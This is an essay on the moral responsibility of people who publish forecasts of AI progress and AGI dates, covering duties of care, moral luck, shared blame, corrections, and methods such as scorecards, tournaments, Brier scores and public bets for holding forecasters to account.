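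| Unintended, from an accurate forecast | A correct recession forecast makes people spend less, which speeds up the recession | A correct forecast that AI will do a job in 2035 empties its training courses in 2027 |
| Intended, from an inaccurate forecast | Someone forecasts a high share price, then sells | A company announces a date for AGI that it disbelieves, to raise money |
| Intended, from an accurate forecast | An army uses a forecast of where refugees will go to attack them | Criminals plan around a sound forecast of when AI will be able to break into banks |

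The fourth label is a little misleading, because the forecaster in that example means well and somebody else intends the harm. The first type is a bigger problem because it covers most of the eight forecasts, including both the Bank's inflation figure and the IPCC's date for the glaciers, even though the Bank did about as well as anyone could and the IPCC's authors ignored a warning. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues recognise this problem, and suggest that forecasters who took all reasonable precautions might escape liability while negligent ones might not. Deciding who is to blame therefore requires knowing how much care the forecaster took, as well as whether the forecast was accurate and whether the forecaster meant well.

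### The argument from care

The main argument for blaming forecasters has four steps:

1. Anyone who publishes something that other people will foreseeably act on, where an error would harm them, owes those people reasonable care.
2. The authors of prominent AI forecasts can foresee that people will act on them.
3. Reasonable care means having evidence, stating uncertainty, disclosing interests and correcting mistakes.
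4. So prominent forecasters who omit these things are to blame, whatever the outcome.

The first three steps do not quite establish the fourth. They show that a careless forecaster did wrong, but a person who did wrong may have an adequate excuse, most likely ignorance. Each step is also open to its own objection.

Critics of the first step can say that readers choose for themselves. A medical student who hears Hinton and picks cardiology has made her own decision, and she could have asked a radiologist about the job as easily as he could. But she can accept a risk only if she knows about it. If she knew that Hinton had no special knowledge of radiologists' work and took his advice anyway, she would have little to complain about. Most students probably heard only that a famous expert was sure. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues point out that forecasters have mostly presumed people's consent to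 such risks, and that consent matters most when vulnerable people have to decide under pressure. Some of the people harmed never make a choice, such as a child whose parents believe an official and stay indoors.

Readers' freedom reduces what a forecaster owes them. The reduction is largest when readers can easily check the forecast and smallest when only the forecaster has the evidence, as Tesla did about its own cars.

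The second step seems to require too much foresight. Hinton thought he was only giving a lecture, and newspapers compared the year Daniel Kokotajlo had once considered most likely with his new median. Neither man seems to owe care to people who heard a version of his forecast that he never gave.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a dispute about how specifically a person must foresee a harm to be to blame for it. John presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. Some philosophers think he is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed that she might break an arm. Others think it is enough that he believed somebody might get hurt. The second view is more plausible, since under the first a man who broke someone's arm by throwing bricks off a roof could escape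 blame for it because he had expected a broken leg. A forecaster therefore needs to foresee only that people making plans will hear the predicted date, not which student will leave which course.

Distortion is also fairly predictable. One expert whom Rostami-Tabar and colleagues interviewed said that people tend to look at the single figure and ignore the range around it. What people remembered from *AI 2027* was its title. A careful forecaster can therefore ask which few words people will remember and make sure that they are true on their own.

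This reply doesn't apply to every forecaster. A graduate student whose blog has forty readers can't foresee that a minister will quote it. Once he has, she can foresee what may happen next, and she owes his listeners some care.

The third step faces the objection that no standard of care exists for unprecedented events. Surgeons can say whether a colleague followed accepted practice because they have done the operation thousands of times, but AGI has not yet arrived, so nobody can say which method a careful forecaster would have used. Two forecasters whose dates differ by decades may therefore both have taken reasonable care. But the rest of the standard needs no track record. Any forecaster can say where a number came from, how unsure they are, what they stand to gain and whether they have changed their mind. If no method is reliable, a careful forecaster also can't be certain, so the objection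 is the weakest defense for forecasters who sound the most certain.

Rostami-Tabar and colleagues drew ten safeguards from their interviews, and some of them suit AI forecasts well. One is a card, rather like a food label, that lists the data, the assumptions, the conditions under which the forecast applies and somebody to contact. A card for *AI 2027* could have fitted in five lines:

- Most likely year: 2027.
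- Two of the authors' medians for AGI: 2028 and 2031.
- Main assumption: each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last (a guess).
- Left out: wars, tariffs and other surprises.
- Contact for corrections: a named author.

Another safeguard is to consider, before publishing, what could go wrong once people have the forecast. Restricting who can see it is also one of the ten safeguards, but it makes no sense when the purpose is to inform the public.

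Forecasters also need to know how much checking is enough. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, the philosopher Gideon Rosen (1999) imagines a walker named Ed who strays onto private land. Ed could have looked up the boundaries in the municipal records, but nobody expects that of walkers. If he watched for signs and missed them, he did enough. Rosen distinguishes this ordinary prudence from the maximal prudence of somebody who does everything possible to avoid harming others. Only ordinary prudence is a duty, but it requires more checking from someone about to tell a whole profession to stop recruiting than from someone guessing over dinner.

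Acting on the fourth step could do harm even if it is true. Scrupulous people take talk of blame to heart more than careless people do, so the wrong forecasters may fall silent. Silence also misleads people, because they keep their earlier beliefs, such as the expectation when the EU negotiated its current budget that human-level AI would arrive in about 2050. Even Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, who catalogue the harm that forecasts do, conclude that giving up forecasting would leave the risks in place and blind people to them.

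The best reply to the worry that blame discourages forecasting is that forecasters have a duty to be careful, not to be right. An honest person can meet that duty in three sentences. She might write that AI will probably do most routine translation by 2030, that she puts the chance at 65%, and that she knows the technology but not the translation business. She would then not be to blame if translators were still busy in 2030. Most lapses also deserve no more than a critical blog post. Some careful people will still keep quiet, which is a good reason to ask only for ordinary prudence. Readers can help by not trusting people who have never made a forecast over people who made one and were wrong, since the first group has avoided errors only by not forecasting.

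A researcher can also have a duty to speak. If she has good evidence of a danger, knows that people count on her to warn them, and says nothing, she misleads them much as De Bernardinis misled the people of L'Aquila. Not every researcher has to publish a date for AGI, but someone who knows something important that nobody else is saying has a duty to say it.

### Equal evidence and opposite outcomes

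The words "whatever the outcome" in the fourth step are the hardest to accept. Suppose Clara forecasts a 75% chance that AI will take over most of the paid work of court interpreters by 2030, and David forecasts the same for bookkeepers. Their evidence is equally good, and both explain their reasoning. In 2030 the interpreters are out of work, and the students who listened to Clara thank her. The bookkeepers are busier than ever, and the students who listened to David have missed out on a good living. According to the argument from care, neither is to blame, but many people would be angry with David.

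The problem of moral luck is that we often judge people for things they don't control, although it seems obvious that we shouldn't. In *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1979) gives the example of a truck driver who has neglected his brakes. If nothing happens, the driver will reproach himself slightly. If he hits and kills a child who runs in front of him, he will blame himself for the death, though he was no more negligent and had no control over the child.

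Nagel suggests that in such cases people seem to multiply the fault by the seriousness of the outcome. David would not be to blame on this account, because he wasn't at fault, and zero fault multiplied by any harm is still zero. But Nagel thinks decisions under uncertainty are harder to explain, since the outcome can turn praise into blame. He argues that if the American Revolution had ended in bloody failure and worse repression, its leaders would have had to blame themselves for what they had brought on their compatriots.

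Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase "moral luck", made a similar point about a painter loosely modelled on Paul Gauguin. The painter leaves his family for his art without knowing if he will succeed, but whether leaving was justified depends partly on his success. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains that Williams was concerned with rational justification, but he thought the point raised a problem for morality too.

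Both examples are about people who stake everything on an outcome, but David told his readers that he would be wrong one time in four and let them decide what to do about it. If he had said he was certain, he would have staked his reputation on the outcome, and he could hardly complain when people held a wrong forecast against him. Nagel doesn't claim to have solved the problem. He admits that holding people accountable for everything that follows from their acts resembles strict liability, the legal rule that makes people pay for harm even when they weren't at fault, and that this seems irrational in morality.

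Experiments give another reason to doubt that the anger at David is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025) describes studies by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery. When people saw two versions of a story that differed only in the outcome, they tended to blame both characters equally. When each person saw only one version, those who read about the worse outcome blamed the character more, almost entirely because they thought he had been more negligent. The public also sees only one outcome when it judges a forecaster. A fairer judge would ask what she would think of the same forecast if events had turned out differently.

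The outcome is still some evidence of carelessness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all forecasters are careless. When careful ones say 80%, they miss 20% of the time, and when careless ones say 80%, they miss 50% of the time. After a miss, the chance that the forecaster was careless rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.2}\approx 71\%$$

An inaccurate forecast is a good reason to look at how the forecaster worked. Once someone judging the forecaster finds that the work was careful, the inaccuracy is almost no reason for blame.

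The philosopher Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how much a person is to blame from how many things he is to blame for. On this view, if Clara and David had both been careless, they would be equally to blame, but David would be to blame for more, because his carelessness would have led people to lose their careers. This seems right, and it is compatible with the fourth step.

Even though David was careful, he shouldn't be indifferent to his inaccurate forecast. Williams used the term agent-regret for the particular regret a lorry driver feels when he kills a child through no fault of his own. We would think less of the driver if he felt only what a bystander feels. David should want to find out what went wrong, tell the people who relied on him and help them if he can.

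### What the forecaster should have known

Ignorance often excuses people, but not when they are to blame for being ignorant. The philosopher Holly Smith calls the earlier act that leaves someone ignorant a "benighting act". In the treadmill story, John might have thrown away the gym's instructions without reading them. Hinton's benighting act was an omission, because he never asked what radiologists do all day. Harman (2011) explains in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* that Rosen thinks we have a duty to take reasonable steps so that we know what we ought to do when the time comes, but no duty to know any particular thing.

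Rosen and Zimmerman both use this idea to argue that blame is much rarer than we think. John is to blame for his ignorance only if he is to blame for throwing the instructions away, and he is to blame for that only if he knew it was wrong. If he didn't know, we have to look for an earlier act that left him ignorant of that, and so on until we find an act he knew was wrong. Few forecasters think "I ought to check this, but I won't", so this argument would excuse nearly all of them.

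A few lapses might still count as blameworthy under Rosen's argument. Eli Lifland knew when *AI 2027* came out that its main graph still needed replacing. But the argument would excuse the IPCC's authors, which seems wrong, because they left a paragraph unchanged after a reviewer had pointed out that it contradicted itself. In *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, FitzPatrick replies to Rosen that people can be to blame for ignorance even if they never knowingly did wrong, because they can fail to find things out through vices that they exercise voluntarily. In forecasters, these vices would include overconfidence and a lack of curiosity. Overconfident forecasters rarely know that they are overconfident, but that doesn't excuse them if they have had plenty of chances to notice.

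A forecaster could also say that he didn't know he owed his audience anything. Rosen gives the example of an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' education but not his daughters', because everyone he respects thinks the same way. Rosen argues that the father is wrong but not to blame, since seeing through the prejudice would have taken extraordinary insight. Some forecasting duties may have been about as hard to see. A scientist on a stage in 2016 could reasonably have failed to think of publishing a resolution criterion. But people have long known that they shouldn't give confident advice about something they haven't looked into.

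De Bernardinis is therefore the most clearly to blame of the eight, since he described what scientists thought before he had heard them. Musk's first date could pass as optimism, but his later ones can't, because by then he knew his dates tended to be too early. The IPCC is to blame for a careless paragraph, and Lighthill for calling his report independent. Hinton is to blame for his advice but not for his forecast about machines. *AI 2027* is to blame for a title whose effect was foreseeable, though this is a small fault in an unusually open piece of work. Anthropic expressed more confidence than its evidence supported, but it also invited the reviewers who found this out. The Bank's 2021 forecast comes closest to a blameless mistake, but the Bank is to blame for its habit of adjusting forecasts to send a message.

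### Paying for mistakes

Some critics think this is too lenient. They want forecasters, particularly paid ones, to be held responsible in proportion to the harm their errors cause. This view has some appeal, because people who relied on a forecast lose just as much whether or not the forecaster was careful.

But the rule would penalize people for publishing useful forecasts. Suppose a forecast has a 90% chance of being right and saving its readers €100 million, and a 10% chance of being wrong and costing them €50 million. On average it is worth €85 million (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50). If the forecaster has to pay for the losses but gets no share of the savings, she can expect to lose €5 million by publishing it, so she would be better off not publishing it. A fair version of the rule would also have to reward her for being right, which nobody proposes.

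Making forecasters pay for provable losses would also lead them to predict too little, because the losses from dismissing a danger are hard to prove. The harm from an error matters more before publication, when a forecaster is deciding how carefully to check her work. Afterwards, it also affects how hard she should try to reach the people who relied on her.

### Sharing responsibility

Forecasts usually cause harm through many people, so each can say that the others would have caused it anyway. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to measure each person's part. If an action helped to cause an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

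$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this action decided the outcome. An action that did not help to cause the outcome scores zero.

If five advisers vote 5–0 to tell a government to plan for AGI by 2028, changing any one adviser's vote would not change the advice. Two of the others would have to switch, making it 3–2, before that adviser's vote was decisive, so $k=2$ and the adviser's degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1) = 1/3$. If the vote had been 3–2, each of the three in the majority would score 1. The scores in the 5–0 case add up to 5/3, so they are not shares of a single total.

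The same measure would give a surprising result for Ursula von der Leyen's forecast if the Commission had relied only on the three company heads. Each would score 1/3 if any one of them would have been enough to convince it, but 1 if it needed all three, because any of them could then have prevented the forecast by keeping quiet.

Responsibility in this sense depends on what actually happened. For blame, Chockler and Halpern take the average degree of responsibility that a person should have expected, given what she knew when she acted. Before the vote, an adviser might have thought a 3–2 majority for her side 50% likely, 4–1 30% likely and 5–0 20% likely. Her degree of blame is

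$$0.5\times1+0.3\times\frac12+0.2\times\frac13\approx 0.72$$

It stays at 0.72 even if the vote turns out to be 5–0. She can't use the others' votes as an excuse if she didn't know about them when she voted.

Another of their examples applies well to forecasters. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If ten commentators publish careless dates and a minister happens to read one of them, only that one contributed to her decision, though the other nine were just as careless.

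Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, so their "blame" is narrower than the moral kind. It also depends on whether we count what a person knew or what they should have known. In one of their examples, a doctor doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame for a patient's death is zero given what he knew, but high given what he should have known. Scores also become tiny in large groups. If 1,001 people vote unanimously, each scores 1/501. When nearly every economist makes the same careless forecast, each one's part in the harm is very small, but each has still failed to take care.

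### What researchers, companies and commentators owe

A person owes more care if she knows things that other people can't easily find out, or if her position makes people listen. Researchers usually have such knowledge and often have such a position. They should say where their expertise ends and explain how they reached their forecasts. They also owe a short public correction when they know that somebody is using their name to calm or alarm the public.

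Researchers owe the public information, and people can then argue about what to do with it. Being responsible for the effects of AI doesn't entitle researchers to decide what the public should want and then publish whichever forecast date would bring it about.

Companies bear the most responsibility because they have evidence that outsiders can't see and they profit when people believe their forecasts. They should publish their doubts as prominently as their hopes, which Tesla failed to do. Inside a company, one person may make the forecast, another may have the data and a third may write the press release, so each can blame the others. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues suggest naming an accountable person or organisation on the forecast's card so that outsiders know whom to ask. A chief executive who gives a date in an interview is already identifiable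 as the person accountable for it, and should be able to explain its basis.

Commentators, including journalists and politicians, often know the least but reach the most people. In a few minutes they can check whose forecast it is, when it was made, and whether the year given is a median or a most likely date, though they can't be expected to rebuild the forecasting model. If they add confidence that the source didn't express, they take on an author's responsibilities for the forecast. Sceptical commentators such as Gary Marcus have the same duties.

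### The duty to correct

Anyone who publishes a forecast has a duty to correct it, and a careful forecaster like David has this duty as much as a careless one. The duty begins as soon as a forecaster changes her mind, which may be years before anyone can prove the forecast wrong.

A good correction says which part was wrong and what the author now believes, and it reaches the people who saw the original. The IPCC's statement on the glaciers left out the first two, giving neither the old date nor a new one. A footnote won't correct a mistake in a title. Hinton eventually explained his mistake very well, but a student who gave up radiology because of him in 2017 would already have been working in another specialty by 2026.

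How soon a correction is due depends on how soon people will act on the forecast. In L'Aquila, a correction was due within hours. Someone who forecasts AGI can usually take a few weeks to think, but not if a parliament is about to vote on a budget that relies on her date. She can reduce the problem by stating in the forecast when she will next review it. If she stops following the subject, she should add a note saying so, because readers will otherwise assume she still believes the forecast.

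## Ways of holding forecasters to account

Unlike the Office for Budget Responsibility, most people who publish predictions of when AGI will arrive answer for them only if they choose to or if somebody else keeps a record.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

Nathan Benaich never defined his "AGI 2027" forecast, but most of his earlier forecasts are easier to check. His annual State of AI Report ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months, and its rules require each to include a named event, a threshold and a deadline. A year later the authors mark each one as a hit, a partial or a miss and give a one-line reason. They say they never edit the original wording or quietly revise a verdict. They have graded 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, for a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

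These percentages don't show how good the forecasts were. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if each event had a 10% chance of happening, but poor if each had an 80% chance. The forecasters say most of the events were unlikely, but they published no probabilities, so readers can't check. Outsiders can also misjudge how difficult the forecasts were. *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the 2025 forecasts "mostly seem like matters of course". Only two of the ten came fully true, and the article's own example, that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales, was a miss.

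The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* lists every verdict with its reasons, so readers can catch generous marking. It counts as a hit a 2021 forecast that small image-recognition models would match the best score of the time, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model it cites scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, which meets neither condition. It also broadens the wording of another forecast, about a company acquiring a chip maker, to "acquires or builds" before marking it a hit, which breaks its own rule. Counting both as misses would lower the hit rate only from 48% to 45%.

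Forecasters who choose which results to show give readers much less evidence of their accuracy. *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* (2025), by the consultancy Forrester, reviewed "some of" its hits and misses, which is too little to calculate its overall accuracy. Benaich's team also has a page of its best calls, State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, but it prints the full record beside them.

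The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made the longest commitment to reviewing his own forecasts. In January 2018 he published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and he promised to review them every year until 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) is the eighth review and keeps the original wording of the forecasts. In it, Brooks explains that he nearly predicted a crash in the price of Bitcoin in 2018 but left it out because he knew nothing about the subject. Geoffrey Hinton could have followed the same rule and made no forecast about radiologists' jobs.

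Self-graders still have a lot of discretion. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) marks seven forecasts before their dates have passed, including one that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 big American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading service, was in five major cities in 2025 and planned to be in ten in 2026, so Brooks concluded that it couldn't reach fifty in 2027 and marked himself right. He probably is right, but his grade depends on another forecast, about how fast Waymo will expand. He also relaxed his definition of "driverless" to allow remote human help, which to his credit made his forecast easier to refute.

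Many of his forecasts take the form "no earlier than", which is a bigger problem. He said that robots able to physically help old people with several tasks would come no earlier than 2028. He now thinks they are "much, much further away" and that he was far too optimistic, but the forecast counts as correct because only an early arrival could have refuted it.

Some forecasters who grade themselves also get the arithmetic wrong. In *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, Habib (2026) criticizes forecasters who advertise their hits and let "the misses expire quietly". His company, World Monitor, publishes AI-generated forecasts about politics and economics, and in July 2026 it released scores for 32 of them. An audit found errors in the scoring, and in October the company withdrew the figures and said so at the top of the article.

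### Scorecards that other people keep

An outsider who tracks forecasts has less reason to flatter the forecaster, but still has to choose which forecasts to include. AI Forecast Ledger, for example, records what it calls the "loudest" public forecasts about AI. In September 2026 it listed eleven. Five had been settled, and one of those had come true. Loud forecasts tend to be bold, and bold forecasts tend to fail, so this 20% hit rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general.

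Suppose Elena makes 20 forecasts and 12 come true. Five of the 20 were bold enough to make headlines, and only one of those came true. Her record then depends on who compiles it:

| Who picks the entries | Forecasts included | Came true | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody who includes everything | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| A scorecard of famous forecasts | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| An archive of failures | 8 | 0 | 0% |
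| Elena, on a page of her best calls | 12 | 12 | 100% |

Archives of failed forecasts are popular, perhaps because they are fun to read. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open. Some entries were not forecasts with a deadline. Andrew Ng said in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future", and the compilers assigned this a deadline of 2021. They also count Mark Zuckerberg's description of his company's goals as a failed prediction.

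A list of missed deadlines can hide forecasts that were too slow, because a forecast that AI will do something by a certain date can miss its deadline only by being too early. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) covers 23 people over 75 years, all but one of whom expected AI too soon, whereas most recent errors about what AI can do were too slow. For example, the researchers whose median date for a very hard mathematical proof was 2054 don't belong on the list, because AI did it before then. The number of misses also depends on the counting method, and Keenable's version that counts every statement has 44 misses by 30 people.

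Lenient grading can produce the opposite bias. AI Prophecy Index (2025) tracks 56 forecasts by three people and uses AI to help write its verdicts. It marks as confirmed Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that big technology companies would earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. It does so by adding up the total revenue of three cloud businesses, which also sell a great deal of ordinary storage and computing.

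Hit-or-miss marking has a further weakness, which is that it treats a forecast that came true a year late exactly like one that never will. Suppose Hugo says in 2024 that there is a 90% chance of AI having some ability by the end of 2025, and Ines says 10%. The ability arrives in 2026. A scorecard with a 2025 deadline marks Hugo wrong and Ines right. Now suppose that each had given the same probability for every year-end from 2025 to 2029, and take the Brier score for each year. Hugo does badly in 2025 and well in the other four years, while Ines does the reverse:

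$$\text{Hugo: }\frac{0.81+4\times0.01}{5}=0.17\qquad\text{Ines: }\frac{0.01+4\times0.81}{5}=0.65$$

A lower score is better, so Hugo now beats Ines easily. If the ability had not arrived by the end of 2029, he would have scored 0.81 and Ines 0.01.

This is a better description of who understood the technology, but anyone who acted on Hugo's 2025 date still lost out. Benaich's team says two of its forecasts came true late, but it still marked them as misses. The 2018 forecast was that access to Asian chip makers would become part of the trade war between America and China, and the 2023 forecast was that a training run would cost over $1 billion. The team argues that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". A scorekeeper can satisfy both concerns by keeping the miss on record and adding the date when the event happened.

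### Tournaments and panels

The case for systematic scoring rests mostly on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In a 2005 book, he reported on 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics, and who gave him about 82,000 forecasts over roughly two decades. Most questions had three possible outcomes, and as a group the experts did slightly worse than if they had given each outcome a one-third chance. When they were wrong, many told him they had been nearly right or only off on the timing. Scorekeepers should therefore be wary of giving credit when a predicted event happens late, unless the forecaster stated a range of dates in advance.

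Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers then ran the Good Judgment Project, part of a tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. According to LabDerIA's *Predictions Ranking Methodology*, published by a Mexican research group on AI and law, more than 5,000 people made over a million forecasts on about 500 questions between 2011 and 2015. The best 2%, whom the project called superforecasters, beat professional analysts with access to secret information by 30%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that they stayed accurate over several years, so luck can't explain much of their success.

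Tournaments score probabilities with rules such as the Brier score, which scorekeepers can split into parts that show why somebody did badly:

$$\text{Brier score}=\text{calibration error}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Resolution measures how well a forecaster distinguishes events that will happen from events that won't, and uncertainty depends only on the questions. Suppose three out of ten events happen. Farid gives every event 30%. Gina gives 60% to five events, including the three that happen, and 0% to the others. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Farid's resolution is zero and his Brier score is 0.21, while Gina's resolution of 0.09 lowers her score to 0.12. A forecaster who always quotes the average therefore does worse than an equally well calibrated one who can tell which events are more likely.

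Several groups now run tournaments or surveys on AI, and one advantage of these is that they show both overestimates and underestimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. The participants had expected too little of AI, but they were not simply timid about technology, since the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also reports that they expected far too much of green technology. Superforecasters thought machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and climate experts thought 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

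Feedback may also help forecasters improve. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. AI researchers were better calibrated by the second year, though superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Two years are too few to show that scoring caused the improvement. Sarma and colleagues recommend holding frequent tournaments on events six to twenty-four months away and giving more weight to the later forecasts of people who do well. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel fits this plan fairly closely, since it runs every month until 2028. In June 2026 it repeated a question from its first round for the first time, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

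Tournaments can't judge forecasters fairly when the meaning of a question changes after they answer it, such as when a test is rewritten. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones. Its author gave up on the forecast after finding that new versions of tests didn't always keep the same scale, that testing methods changed, and that much of the data came from the same few sources.

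The larger failure is that the most influential forecasters don't take part in these panels. Hardly anyone makes plans based on an anonymous panellist's 23% estimate. Chief executives have more influence, but they give their predicted dates in interviews instead.

### Bets

Forecasters can hold each other to account by betting, which needs no organiser. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich and two of Ehrlich's colleagues that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich's side chose five metals and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay him. The inflation-adjusted price fell by more than half, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

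Simon's famous win was only one result, and economists who later replayed the bet over every ten-year period since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won about six times in ten. Ehrlich did not change his mind after losing, and metal prices were a poor test of the disagreement, which was over whether a growing population would run out of resources.

Bets about AI show how much depends on the odds. In December 2024 the sceptic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-quality books and long programs without bugs. If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if it fails, Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. Somebody who stakes $a$ to win $b$ gains on average only if the chance of winning is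 above

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. He could expect to profit only if AI's chance of success was above 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%, so he was publicly very confident. Marcus's side of the bet was worth taking for anyone who put the chance below 91%, including someone who thought AI would probably succeed, so we can infer little from it about how sceptical Marcus was.

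The single hit in AI Forecast Ledger also comes from a bet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bet Paul Christiano that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano had put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky had said only that it was above 16%. The gold medal is therefore real evidence for Yudkowsky's estimate over Christiano's, by about two to one, but calling it a "hit" suggests he had predicted that it would happen.

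Bets on human extinction need a different design, because someone who bet on extinction and won couldn't collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. But that amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year, and people who don't expect the world to end also accept loans at that rate. Small stakes are a weak check on forecasters in general. Losing $2,000 matters to a professor, but it can't offset the money a company head may raise by predicting an exciting date.

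### Disclosure, corrections and the press

Disclosing an interest helps readers only if they learn of it in time. OpenAI funded the development of the mathematics test FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this, and that the disclosure came on the day OpenAI announced its model o3's performance. Anyone who had forecast scores on the test before then lacked this relevant information.

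Sarma and colleagues ask for clearer disclosure of funding and institutional ties, and for open data and code where possible. They also want outsiders to test influential forecasting models by challenging the assumptions, rerunning the calculations and comparing the predictions with events. The institutions that do this should be independent of the companies whose future is being forecast. The critic titotal did much of this for the *AI 2027* model, but nobody had appointed him, and a forecast goes unchecked if nobody volunteers to test it. The review of economic forecasts at the Bank of England is closer to their proposal.

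Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that AI researchers should take more responsibility, describe their systems precisely and accept a heavier burden of proof. She also recommends more varied funding, audits that don't take a developer's claims for granted, compulsory transparency at least for AI that governments use, and better technical training for journalists. Regulators could start with existing laws on consumer protection, product liability and fraud.

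Like the rules against AI washing, most of these measures work best on claims about what AI can do today. The burden of proof should also apply to sceptics, because researchers who had to support their bold claims but not their dismissive ones would learn to be dismissive. Thais herself wrote that language models were "perhaps of limited practical utility", which now looks like a serious underestimate.

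A correction reaches more readers if it stays attached to the original forecast. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented the average expert as giving a 23% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030. The panel had actually estimated what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. An expert who is sure that this share will be 23% thinks there is no chance that most panellists will choose that scenario. After critics pointed this out, the institute reworded both its report and the announcement, but it could not change the articles and conversations that had already used the old version. A forecaster who gave a date on a podcast has even less control over how others repeat it.

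Journalists can help by reporting a forecaster's record alongside the new forecast. One sentence would be enough in most stories. When Elon Musk announces a new date for self-driving cars, for example, a reporter can mention that he has missed seven earlier ones. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), an article in Vox, reported the results of the 2022 tournament to general readers, but its headline added "They were all wrong", which is too harsh for people who gave probabilities.

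### Does scoring do more harm than good?

One objection is that scoring penalizes forecasters who make specific predictions more than those who stay vague. In December 2024, *The National Law Review* published predictions from 65 experts about AI and law in 2025, which LabDerIA broke down into 141 claims to check. The claims had no probabilities, exact deadlines or agreed tests, and many were too vague to be proved wrong.

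One proposal is to filter forecasts before scoring them. Two people judge whether a forecast has a yes-or-no answer, specifies who will act, gives a date, names a public source that can be used to check it and concerns something uncertain. A forecast that meets at most one of these conditions goes back for rewriting. One that meets all five should pass Tetlock's clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could say for certain whether it had come true.

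The filter works for people who agree to enter. For everybody else, a scorekeeper could report the number of forecasts that were too vague to grade beside the hits and misses. AI Prophecy Index leaves vague forecasts out of its hit rate, which is fair to the forecasters but doesn't penalize them for vagueness. Journalists could prevent much of the problem by asking for a probability, a date and a test when they collect predictions.

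Hindsight bias is hard to remove from the grading of forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened. A grader who knows the outcome can likewise read a vague forecast as a success, or a reasonable one as foolish.

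Fixing the wording and the test in advance removes some of this bias. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting programs, records forecasts on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter. AI Forecast Ledger has two AI models check its verdicts separately, though models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes. Neither technique helps with a forecast that came without a test, such as Musk's prediction of AI "smarter than any human".

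The objection about shaming deserves the most weight, since a mocking website, like talk of blame, may silence careful people first. In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability and found that it encourages careful thought mainly when people know, before they form a view, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience that wants accuracy and cares how they reached their conclusion. People who have already committed themselves to a view tend to defend it when they have to justify it. An archive of old quotations marked as wrong meets almost none of these conditions. A tournament with rules explained at the start, or a review of what the forecaster knew, comes much closer to meeting them.

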